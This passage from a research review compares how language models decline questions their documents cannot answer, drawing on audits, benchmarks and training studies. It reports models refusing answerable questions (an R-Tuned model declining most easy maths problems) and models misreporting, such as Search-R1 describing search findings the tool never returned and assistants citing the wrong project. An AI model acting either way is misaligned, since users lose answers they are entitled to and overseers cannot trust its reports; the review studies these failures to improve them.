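That is a different project, but a reader who follows the citation will find a real World Bank document about climate resilience in Nigeria and may well conclude that the answer is correct. To catch the mistake, the reader has to notice that the project's name changed between the question and the answer. The parking assistant would make the same mistake if it answered the refund question with the rules on refunding visitor vouchers and linked to the council's page on vouchers.

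Dandapani and colleagues rightly consider this the more worrying of the two failures for an institution. Many services add citations so that users can verify answers, but here the citation makes the error harder to see. They call the description of the project fabricated, but nothing they quote shows that it is false, and it could be an accurate description of the wrong project.

GPT-5 declined both questions and said in each case that its materials lacked the information.

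### "Answered" does not mean "false"

Apertus gave a substantive answer to 384 borderline questions and 130 off-topic ones. The audit's judge did not check whether the answers were true, so they can at most be counted as unsupported, and the number of fabrications among them is unknown.

It could be much lower for the trivia questions, because they have well-known answers, many of which will have appeared in a large model's training data. Some of the 130 replies are presumably correct, as are some of GPT-5's 27. A World Bank assistant that correctly names a capital city violates its specification without misinforming anyone.

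True answers are probably rarer for the borderline questions, because each question began as a claim that a model had made up. But the judge's instructions could also count a reply as an answer if it points out the false assumption, or if it is like the reply about the Nigerian project, which may be true but irrelevant. A few of the questions had answers in the documents after all.

PolicyBench is more informative here because the judge had the correct answers. When GPT-4o answered without support, 67% to 77% of its answers were unacceptable. That range can't be applied to the World Bank assistant, but it is a reason not to assume that unsupported answers about obscure official rules are mostly harmless.

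### Questions that the World Bank documents do answer

A model can abstain more often because it is more reluctant to answer any question. To rule this out, Dandapani and colleagues also asked 189 questions that a single document answers and 136 that mostly require combining several passages. Two LLM judges graded the replies. In this table, "wrong" means the model gave a substantive answer that both judges marked incorrect.

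| Questions | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document (189) | Apertus | 69.0% | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| | GPT-5 | 84.7% | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Mostly several passages (136) | Apertus | 58.5% | 25.7% | 1.1% |
| | GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.1% | 0.4% |

GPT-5 declined 72% of the borderline questions and under 5% of the answerable ones. Taken at face value, these rates mean that it distinguished between the two rather than simply being cautious about both. Apertus had equally few false refusals but was much worse at detecting when the documents lacked an answer.

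The figures in the last column may be inaccurate. Dandapani and colleagues report in an appendix that when a person labelled 90 of the replies, the two judges agreed with that person about whether a reply was a refusal only 66% and 63% of the time. The sample wasn't random, so these percentages can't be used to correct the rates, but with agreement that low, the rates are a poor basis for precise claims.

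The label also misses some replies that a user would experience as refusals. Asked about a digital project in Sierra Leone, Apertus answered that there was no reference to its approval and listed other projects in the country. The documents record a $50 million grant. Dandapani and colleagues treat the reply as a wrong answer because the model went on to list other projects, but the reply was also a false denial that the documents contained the information.

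Another part of the audit suggests that false refusals may be more common on harder questions. It uses 110 questions of the form "Given that [claim], ...", all drawn from the documents. When the claim was true, GPT-5 gave the reference answer to 67.3% of them without documents, but to only 21.8% with the search switched on. The audit does not break down the failures, but one published reply suggests that some may have been false refusals. Asked a question containing a false claim about an electrification programme called UAF, GPT-5 answered that its materials did not mention UAF. Dandapani and colleagues count this in its favour because the retrieved passages did not mention UAF. But the knowledge base contains the answer, so for the user it was a false refusal. On the same question, Apertus expanded UAF as the US Agency for International Development and agreed with the false claim.

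Wrong answers to answerable questions deserve as much attention as responses to out-of-scope questions. Many of Apertus's wrong answers to answerable questions attached real figures to the wrong names. In one reply, it gave Comoros's grant figure for Madagascar and Mozambique's for Comoros, and made up a figure for Mozambique.

How much these errors matter depends on what users ask. Suppose that one question in ten is borderline and the rest are answerable. At the audit's rates, about 3% of all questions would get an unsupported answer from GPT-5, and about 7% would be answerable questions that it got wrong. For Apertus, the figures would be about 8% and 14–23%. With this mix, testing a service only on out-of-scope questions would miss most of its errors.

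### Comparing the two studies

GPT-4o declined 61% of the Singapore questions at best, and GPT-5 declined 72% of the borderline World Bank questions. The 11-point difference can't be read as progress between the models, because the questions, documents and prompts also differed. The Singapore questions ask for facts that an agency had published and the testers had removed, and GPT-4o was given short entries on related topics. The World Bank questions were developed from invented claims, and the models searched more than 1,600 long documents. Either set could be harder to decline. Changing the prompt alone moved GPT-4o's rate by 20 points.

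Comparisons within each study are much safer, because everything else stayed the same. The abstention rate changed by tens of percentage points with the instructions and the choice of entries in the Singapore study, which held the model fixed, and with the choice of model in the UN audit, which held the set-up fixed. A rate for "GPT-4o" or "RAG" alone therefore means little, and even a rate for a particular assistant can go out of date. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) announces a version of the model that follows instructions better, which might well decline to answer more often than the audited version.

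Both studies also show that a model given documents may still answer from outside them. GPT-4o was explicitly told to say "I don't know" and still answered 39% of the questions in its best setting. GPT-5 answered 28% of the borderline questions, or more if the judge overcounted refusals, and Apertus answered 77%.

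## Do newer, larger or reasoning models abstain better?

To see whether models are getting better at abstaining, testers need to ask many models the same questions under the same conditions. AbstentionBench did this on a large scale in 2025. Other benchmarks now cover newer models, though most give the models no documents to work from.

### Size and reasoning in 2025

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues took 17 datasets from earlier research and made the other three by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems, so a word problem might read only "How many apples does she have left?" They tested 20 models, mainly measuring the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

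Results varied enormously between datasets. Some models abstained almost every time on a collection of questions with no known answer, but almost never on MediQ, a medical dataset. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B, a fairly small open model, had the two best averages. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed its average.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. They compared two reasoning models, which write out their working before they give a final answer, with the ordinary models they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The models in each pair share an architecture and pretraining, so a difference between them should come from the reasoning training. Abstention fell even on maths and science questions, the subjects the training was meant to improve.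 The reasoning models often made up the missing part of a problem and then solved it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved in the early stages but fell in the last, which used reinforcement learning to reward answers that software could check. This result provides some of the experimental support that Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading lacked.

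Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which stayed flat on one set of altered maths problems and got worse on another. The same experiment with OpenAI's o1 had mixed results. The models' written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer, so in at least some failures the model had produced signs of a problem before it answered.

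Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step has less consistent effects than training it to do so. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models abstention capability for unanswerable questions*, found that such prompts helped GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, but that DeepSeek-V3 and Llama2-7B did better without them. They also found that larger models generally did better, though unevenly, and that a new version of a model was not reliably better than the old one.

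The 24% drop is weak evidence for a general rule about reasoning, because it comes from only two pairs of models and all of these models are now old. More importantly, leading models now routinely reason, yet they differ hugely in how often they abstain.

### Eight recent models on Arctic science

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all set to high reasoning effort, on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research findings. The options for each question are the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". A second version of each question replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so only abstaining is scored as correct. Each model answered both versions three times and was given no documents.

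Wilcox and colleagues count an abstention as false if one of the options was right. They call it a false commitment when a model picks an option even though none is right. The last column below is approximate and is calculated from their published figures.

| Model | False abstention | False commitment | Rise in abstention when the right answer is gone (points) | Share of answers that were right when the right answer was on offer |
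|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 98.5% | 1.5 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 97.9% | 1.9 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 91.4% | 2.6 | 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 89.7% | 3.9 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 53.1% | 10.8 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 52.5% | 6.2 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 49.0% | 2.5 | 59% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 25.9% | 11.1 | 92% |

ChatGPT Astra is presumably GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. In one generation, OpenAI's leading model went from almost never abstaining to abstaining most of the time.

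Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the rise was statistically clear for just two models, Fable 5.1 and Astra. Most of the difference between models is therefore in how readily they decline in general, whether or not one of the options is correct.

"False abstention" is a harsh label here, though, because these models had no documents, and a model that never learned an obscure finding about sea ice is right to decline. Astra's abstentions look well chosen. Out of 100 questions whose options included the right answer, it got about 34 right and 3 wrong and declined the rest, while GPT-5.6 Sol got about 58 right and 42 wrong. Some of Sol's extra correct answers must have been luck, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

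Astra has a weakness that these totals don't show. It answered 37% of the questions when the right option was included and 26% when it was removed. On the simplest reading, when the right option was removed, Astra chose a wrong one for about seven in ten of the questions it would otherwise have answered. The wrong options are close variants of the real finding, with a different number or the opposite trend, so Astra may have picked the nearest match, much as Apertus did with the Nigerian climate project.

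No Arctic scientist checked the questions, and nobody knows how many of the official answers are wrong. If many are wrong, some of the abstentions counted against a model were justified.

### Knowing more or declining more

A model can give fewer wrong answers either because it knows more or because it declines to answer more often when it doesn't know. The best data for separating the two come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The original version has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no documents or search tools and are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model classifies each reply as right, partly right, wrong or declined.

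The main result is a net score. Much like CRAG's score, it is the percentage of questions that a model gets right minus the percentage that it gets wrong. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (partly right + wrong + declined)

It is easy to misread this as the share of a model's answers that are false. It is actually the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer. If accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, then

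share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

The first factor on the right is how much the model doesn't know, and the second is how it responds when it doesn't know.

When Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. A program that declined every question would have come fourth. The leader now is Claude Fable 5.2, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The gap between those two figures means that about 12% of its answers to the whole test were wrong. The same arithmetic fills in the missing figures for some earlier models:

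| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Anthropic's models improved over the year entirely through greater knowledge. The share of questions not answered correctly fell from 64% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 21% for Fable 5.2. But when it didn't answer correctly, Fable 5.2 was slightly more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Fable 5.1 had slightly more knowledge than Fable 5 but declined less often, and the two effects cancelled out in the net score (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

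Fable 5.2's row comes from a revised test that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version, so the table probably understates Fable 5.2's lead in knowledge. The hallucination rates are also hard to compare, because each model's rate covers only the questions it missed. The questions Fable 5.2 misses are presumably the hardest ones, where gaps in knowledge may be harder to recognise.

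OpenAI's recent models give fewer wrong answers mostly because they decline more often. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose by 4 points. No model at the time answered more than about 67% of the questions correctly, so Astra missed at least 33% and Sol at least 37%. The extra knowledge can therefore have cut wrong answers by at most about 11%, while declining more often cut them by 45%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

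Google's change was even larger. Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have a rate of 4%, the lowest on the current test. They are not direct successors to Gemini 3 Flash, which was a cheaper kind of model, but the fall is too large for that difference to matter much.

Developers can evidently change this rate a lot between releases, sometimes upwards. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5's rate rose to 50% because the model answered more often when unsure. What a model does when it doesn't know the answer therefore seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on its general ability.

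### Why a low hallucination rate isn't enough

Larger models don't always have lower hallucination rates either. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the original test was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A model can get a low rate just by declining to answer nearly every question, which is easy for a model that knows very little. In the first set of results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, well below Claude 4.1 Opus's, but it got only 16% of the questions right.

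Gemini 4 Carbon is among the most capable models available, so it isn't a case of that kind, but its caution may still mean it gives fewer correct answers. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Carbon's net score is at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, Carbon's accuracy is therefore no higher than about 66%, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. Carbon also gives wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2.

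Fable 5.2 leads the ranking under the benchmark's penalty of one point for a wrong answer. With a penalty of three points, it would score 43, and Carbon would beat it if Carbon's accuracy were above about 49%. A council worried about invented fees might well prefer Carbon's behaviour.

Hallucination rates from different tests also measure different things. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Artificial Analysis put the same model at 51%. Both sources report that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of these figures predicts how often a resident asking about parking would get a false answer.

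### Do results without documents carry over?

GovTech's Responsible AI Bench comes closest to the council's situation. It repeats the leave-one-out test on PolicyBench with a strict prompt, giving the model either all the remaining entries or those that the HyDE search retrieves. In the August 2026 run, the average score was 58%, and the 42 scores on GovTech's leaderboard ranged from 24% to 70%. All but three were between 50% and 70%, a much narrower spread than on the tests without documents.

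An LLM judge produces the score in two stages. It first checks whether the model abstained, then grades any answer for accuracy on a three-level scale. GovTech doesn't explain in its summary how the stages combine, so the score can't be read as a plain abstention rate. A model with 58% may have declined 58% of the questions, or declined fewer and earned some credit for true answers from memory.

Foo and colleagues' results for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o give a rough idea of how much has changed. With the strict prompt, and averaging over the same two ways of supplying entries, it declined about 55% of the questions. That would put it a little below the 2026 average if only declining earns credit. If acceptable answers also earn full credit, its score would be about 66%, which is in the top third. The judge and other details may have changed since, and the 2026 average probably includes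 some weak models. Even so, the best score in 2026 is only 4 to 15 points above GPT-4o's, a small gain for almost two years in which models improved greatly at most other things.

The same leaderboard shows how often each model refuses harmful requests, which is a poor predictor of how well it abstains. The ten models that refused at least 90% of harmful requests averaged 57% on the leave-one-out test, compared with 59% for the nine that refused 83% or less.

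Results with and without documents are likely to differ. Without documents, a model has to judge how reliable its memory is, whereas with them it has to compare the question with the passages and leave its memory out of the answer. AA-Omniscience also rewards correct answers from memory, which the council wants to avoid. Fable 5.2 can answer far more questions correctly from memory than a 2025 model could, so it could break the council's rule against this more often and still tell residents fewer falsehoods.

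GPT-5's results differed between the two kinds of test. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience placed it among the worse models at declining questions when given no documents. In the United Nations audit, however, it was far better than Apertus at declining borderline questions, apparently without refusing more of the answerable ones. Ruling out GPT-5 because of its hallucination rate would therefore have meant rejecting the better of the audit's two models, although the two tests may have used different reasoning settings.

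## What makes a system decline what it cannot answer, and what does that cost?

A council that has chosen a model can still change how often its assistant abstains by adding checks before the model answers or rewriting the model's instructions. A developer can also train the model to abstain more. Each remedy also makes the assistant decline some questions that its documents answer, and these losses add up. If a scope gate wrongly stops 3% of answerable questions, a later check stops 8% of the rest, and the model declines 5% of what remains, residents will get no answer to about 15% of the questions the council's pages cover.

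### Scope gates

The first check is a scope gate, software that compares the question with a description of the service, a list of page titles (as in the Portuguese assistant) or some sample questions, and sends a fixed reply if the match is poor. A small classifier can make the comparison, which takes less computation than calling a large model. GovTech, for example, publishes two models that detect off-topic content in a conversation.

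A gate will stop the question about the swimming pool but let the refund question through, because "Do I get money back for my permit?" resembles the permit pages more closely than many answerable questions do. Making the gate stricter won't help, because it would probably block some of those answerable questions first. For example, "My carer comes on Tuesdays, where can she leave the van?" may share hardly any words with the page on visitor vouchers that answers it. A stricter gate could also block follow-ups such as "And for a second one?", unless its input includes the earlier turns.

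Baidya's system looks up each question in a knowledge graph, a map of named things and the links between them that software extracted from the documents. When a question asked whether a contract prohibited reverse engineering, the lookup found nothing relevant and the system correctly abstained. When another asked for Iceland's GDP, the lookup found Iceland, its location and a nickname, and the system made up a figure. The system uses a trained planner, but a simple gate that looks for a familiar subject would make the same mistake.

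### Checking whether the passages contain the answer

After the search, a sufficiency check tests whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. The crudest version is a cut-off on the search score, like the one in Tlaxcala that caused so many refusals of questions the documents covered. A better version gives the question and passages to a language model and asks whether the answer is there. The instructions have to tell the model to distinguish passages that answer the question from those merely on the same subject.

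An ordinary search tool always returns passages, so a model using it gets no direct sign that a search has failed. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) measured the effect of letting the tool report that it found nothing adequate. The study tested agents, which here means models that can search several times before answering.

The researchers used 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. In a leave-one-out test, they ran each question once with the full index and once after deleting the articles that answered it, along with any other passage that could leak the answer. They tested seven agents and allowed each up to eight searches per question. The agents' instructions did not mention that the tool might refuse.

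At first the tool refused whenever the articles were missing, as if it had a perfect sufficiency check. It returned a short message saying that it had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information. The table gives results for the unanswerable version of the questions, averaged over the two collections that the questions came from:

| Agent | Abstained: ordinary tool | Abstained: refusing tool | Wrong: ordinary tool | Wrong: refusing tool |
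|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 62% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 14% | 52% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 51% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 96% | 94% |

For the two Qwen models and Haiku, average abstention rose from 24% to 84% and wrong answers fell from 65% to 10%. The other agents mostly carried on answering. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 relied on parametric knowledge, and gave a correct answer with no supporting passage to 39% of the questions. For the council, every one of those answers would be unsupported, and the two models also gave at least as many wrong ones. (The scoring matched strings of text, so it probably counted some correct answers as wrong.)

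Developers trained Search-R1, a small model, to search by rewarding it only for correct answers. After a refusal, it searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of the resulting wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding that the tool had never returned. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that developers train most leading search agents with this kind of reward, and proposes letting agents choose to abstain.

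The wording of the refusal mattered too. Among the three agents that responded well, average abstention was 79% when the tool returned an empty list, 84% with the explanation, and 92.5% when the message also included a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown". When the tool returned the usual passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant, abstention was only 29%, hardly more than without the warning. With the ordinary tool, 65% of the agents' wrong answers contained something copied from an irrelevant passage. A council that adds a sufficiency check should therefore withhold the passages that fail it rather than just label them as doubtful.

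### What realistic checks achieve

No real check is perfect, so Chandradevan and colleagues also tried several that a developer could use today. One uses the pattern of search scores to estimate whether the search succeeded. Another is a cross-encoder, a small model that reads the question and a passage together and rates how well they match. The researchers calibrated these checks on separate questions so that the tool would wrongly refuse on at most 5% of answerable ones, or 10% in a looser version. The strictest check used a language model to reject any passage that was merely on topic, and it had no limit on wrong refusals.

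These are the results for Qwen3-8B on the 257 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries:

| Check | Abstained when unanswerable | Answerable questions with at least one wrong refusal | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 0% | 31.5% |
| Search scores | 25.7% | 5.4% | 31.1% |
| Cross-encoder, 5% target | 29.2% | 4.3% | 31.5% |
| Cross-encoder, 10% target | 45.1% | 8.2% | 30.7% |
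| Strict language model | 53.7% | 28.4% | 30.4% |
| Perfect check | 90.7% | 0% | 31.5% |

Loosening the cross-encoder's target raised abstention by 16 points and wrong refusals by about 4. Switching from that setting to the strict language model raised abstention by another 9 points, but wrong refusals by another 20.

Across all the agents, the search tool wrongly refused at least once during 1% to 23% of answerable questions with the calibrated checks, and during 16% to 58% with the strict one. An agent can recover from a refusal by searching again or answering from memory. Qwen3-8B got most of the answerable questions wrong anyway, so refusals could not have lowered its score much. The harm was clearer for Haiku on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. The strict check refused at least once during 52% of the answerable questions, and Haiku's correct answers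 fell from 54% to 45%.

The researchers had set the cut-offs using Qwen3-8B's searches, and the calibration also failed to transfer to Haiku. With the check on search scores, the tool wrongly refused Haiku at least once on 12% to 14% of answerable questions, well above the 5% target. Haiku searches several times per question, which gives the tool more chances to refuse. A council that replaces its model would have to calibrate the check again.

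The refund question might be harder for these checks than the test questions were, because the council's pages lack only one rule and still contain plenty about permits and payments. Deleting whole articles for the tests removed about 30 passages at a time.

### Strict instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use only the passages and to decline if they don't contain the answer. In the Singapore tests, stricter wording raised GPT-4o's abstention by about 20 points. Chandradevan and colleagues added one sentence telling the agents to answer "unknown" if the search results contained no supporting evidence. Abstention rose from 24% to 32% among the three agents that responded to refusals, and from 1% to 17% for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. These two Claude models therefore responded more to the instruction than to a refusal from the tool, while the other three responded more to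 the refusal.

The sentence did not clearly reduce accuracy on answerable questions, but that result isn't guaranteed. The plain RAG system in the Korean study also had a strict instruction, and it declined about a fifth of the questions it should have answered.

The instruction can remove correct answers as well as wrong ones. For Opus 5.5, the share of unanswerable questions it answered correctly from memory fell by 16 percentage points, and the share it answered wrongly fell by 4. The council would count both as improvements, but a user would have lost about four correct answers for every wrong one avoided. For Sonnet 5.5, most of the answers that disappeared were wrong.

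Developers can also put worked examples in the prompt. Liang and colleagues used five, one of them an unanswerable question. With these examples, Qwen2.5-3B abstained on 59% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, while its false refusals rose from 19% to 23%. The 32-billion-parameter version's abstention rate rose from 57% to 66% and its false refusals from 11.5% to 15%, but the 7-billion-parameter version abstained slightly less often. Examples are easy to try, but a council can't assume they will work with its model.

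### Asking the user instead of declining

Sometimes the system can't answer yet but could if the user supplied a missing detail. Baidya built a gate that chooses between answering, asking and abstaining. It applies these rules in order:

1. If the retrieved passages differ too much from one another, ask a clarifying question.
2. If the best passage matches poorly and few of the question's words appear in the passages, abstain.
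3. If the question looks vague, for instance because it is very short or contains an unexplained "it", ask.
4. If a separate call to a language model finds that the passages are insufficient, abstain or ask, depending on its verdict.
5. Otherwise, answer.

"How much is it?" would trigger the third rule. The refund question would probably pass the first three rules, so only the language model could decline to answer it.

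Baidya tested the gate on 900 questions, split equally by the action each called for. The table shows how often the system chose the right action. The 61% is calculated from the overall score. The paper gives conflicting figures for plain RAG, so the table uses the ones that agree with plain RAG's overall score.

| Right action | Plain RAG | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 81% | 61% |
| Ask | 12% | 40% |
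| Abstain | 9% | 13% |
| All questions | 34% | 38% |

A system that answered everything would score 33%, so the overall gain is small. With the gate, the system asked for clarification much more often when it should have, but it failed to answer about four in ten answerable questions and still failed to abstain in most cases where it should have. The hallucination rate fell from 42.7% to 33.8%, partly because the system answered fewer questions. A version with better retrieval and no gate answered more questions, and its hallucination rate rose to 51.7%.

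Baidya then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose the action. It abstained on 58% of the questions where it should have, and he takes this as evidence that a system has to learn to abstain in training. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the trained model was tested on different questions. Each of its inputs also included a list of missing details, which his software always left empty when the right action was to answer, and a live service would not provide that clue.

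The trained model was still poor at identifying when to ask. It also chose the right action for 78% of single questions but only 26% of those within a conversation, probably because long conversations exceeded its input limit and lost their earlier turns. This is a serious weakness because the method depends on continuing the conversation.

### Rewarding abstention in training

Reinforcement learning can change the model itself. The model writes several replies to the same question, software scores them, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely.

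*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model writes four replies to a question and one is an abstention. If the other three are wrong, the average score is −0.75, so the abstention scores above average and training encourages it. If the other three are right, the average is 0.75, so the abstention scores below average and training discourages it. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong.

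In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the CRAG benchmark and tested it with retrieved documents. When abstentions and wrong answers both scored −1 in training, the model answered 60.3% of the questions correctly and 39.5% incorrectly. When abstentions scored 0 instead, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly. This directly supports the theoretical argument by Kalai and colleagues that a change in grading would reduce fabrication, at least for a small model.

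The reward for abstaining works like an adjustable confidence threshold. If it is a, guessing pays when p − (1 − p) > a, which means when p is above (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three settings:

| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% confidence | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% confidence | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

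Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. The next increase reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the size of this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

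### Abstain-R1

Liang and colleagues used a different reward to train Abstain-R1, which is based on Qwen2.5-3B. They first fine-tuned the model on 4,600 worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning to a set of maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the scores were:

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
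| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Not possible | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies what is missing |

Abstention ranks above an error if the question is unanswerable, but is the worst possible response if it is answerable. A model that correctly classifies a question as answerable should therefore always guess. Suppose a model assigns probability u to a question being unanswerable, and has an even chance of answering correctly if it is answerable. Answering is worth 0.5(1 − u) on average. Abstaining with the right explanation is worth u − (1 − u), which is higher only when u is above 0.6.

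This reward trains a model to recognise faulty questions, not to abstain when it lacks the knowledge to answer, so it suits a problem with an undefined variable better than the refund question.

The results on Liang and colleagues' own test, with two variants, were:

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: false refusals | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained with the right reason |
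|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No penalty for false refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Abstain-R1 abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which abstained on 52.2%. But DeepSeek-R1 had far fewer false refusals, at 8.5%.

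The last row shows the results of similar training without unanswerable questions. Compared with the model trained that way, Abstain-R1 answered 10 points fewer of the answerable questions correctly and declined a fifth of them instead of almost none. Liang and colleagues conclude that the gains did not reduce performance on answerable questions, but that is true only in comparison with the original model. The extra training on problems with answers had improved Abstain-R1 enough to hide the loss caused by teaching it to abstain.

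### The "I don't know" data in K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how a developer included abstention in the training of a large general model with 375 billion parameters. The team produced the data as follows:

1. Software collected passages from public sources, and a language model wrote six factual questions and answers from each.
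2. Filters removed badly formed questions and confirmed that the passage supported each answer.
3. A language model reviewed the questions that remained. If the answer depended on a particular source or date that the question didn't specify, as with a product's calories or a current policy, it changed the target answer to "I don't know".
4. A model answered each question four times. The team kept the abstentions and the fully correct replies, and discarded the rest.

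During reinforcement learning, a correct answer to an answerable question received 1 point, an abstention 0.25 and an error 0, so guessing scored higher on average than abstaining if the guess had more than a 25% chance of being right. On questions with the target "I don't know", only abstentions received points.

The flagship model's progress shows in its results on AA-Omniscience, the test of hard factual questions without documents:

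| Stage | Right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.5% | 84.9% |
| Specialist trained on following instructions and abstaining | 23.8% | 79.2% |
| After merging five specialists | 24.5% | 65.1% |
| Final model, after further fine-tuning | 23.0% | 25.3% |

Wrong answers fell from about 65% of all questions to 19%, while the share of right answers barely changed. It is hard to say how much the abstention data contributed, because the specialist trained directly on it improved by less than 6 points, and most of the drop came in the last stage, which used many kinds of data. The team also generated its training replies with the AA-Omniscience prompt, so the model may have learned to abstain partly in response to that wording.

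The third step of the data process could be unhelpful for a service that answers from documents. "How much is a resident's parking permit?" names no council or date, so the review would probably give it the target "I don't know". That target is right for a model working from memory, but the parking assistant should answer the question from the council's price page. A model can presumably learn to tell the two situations apart, but these results don't test whether it did.

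### Does trained abstention carry over to new subjects?

Abstain-R1 improved on benchmarks that were not part of its training, but much less than on Liang and colleagues' own test, which resembled its training data. Its abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 10 points on Abstain-QA and 9 on SelfAware, compared with 59 on their own test.

Training a model to decline some questions can also make it decline too often on other tasks. Wei and colleagues compared their method with an older one, R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it had failed to answer correctly in all 256 attempts. After training on CRAG's factual questions, the R-Tuned model declined 91.3% of a set of school maths problems and solved only 2.4%. The original model had solved 83%, and the model trained with their three-level reward solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%. The habit of declining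 that the model learned from R-Tuning appears to have spread to problems it could easily solve.

*You Only Pass Once* (2026) suggests that training on more varied data reduces unnecessary abstention. The paper describes a small add-on trained for a model whose parameters stayed fixed. When the training questions came from a single source, the add-on abstained unnecessarily on 26.9% of questions from HellaSwag, a dataset not used in its training. With the same number of questions from two sources, the figure fell to 9.9%.

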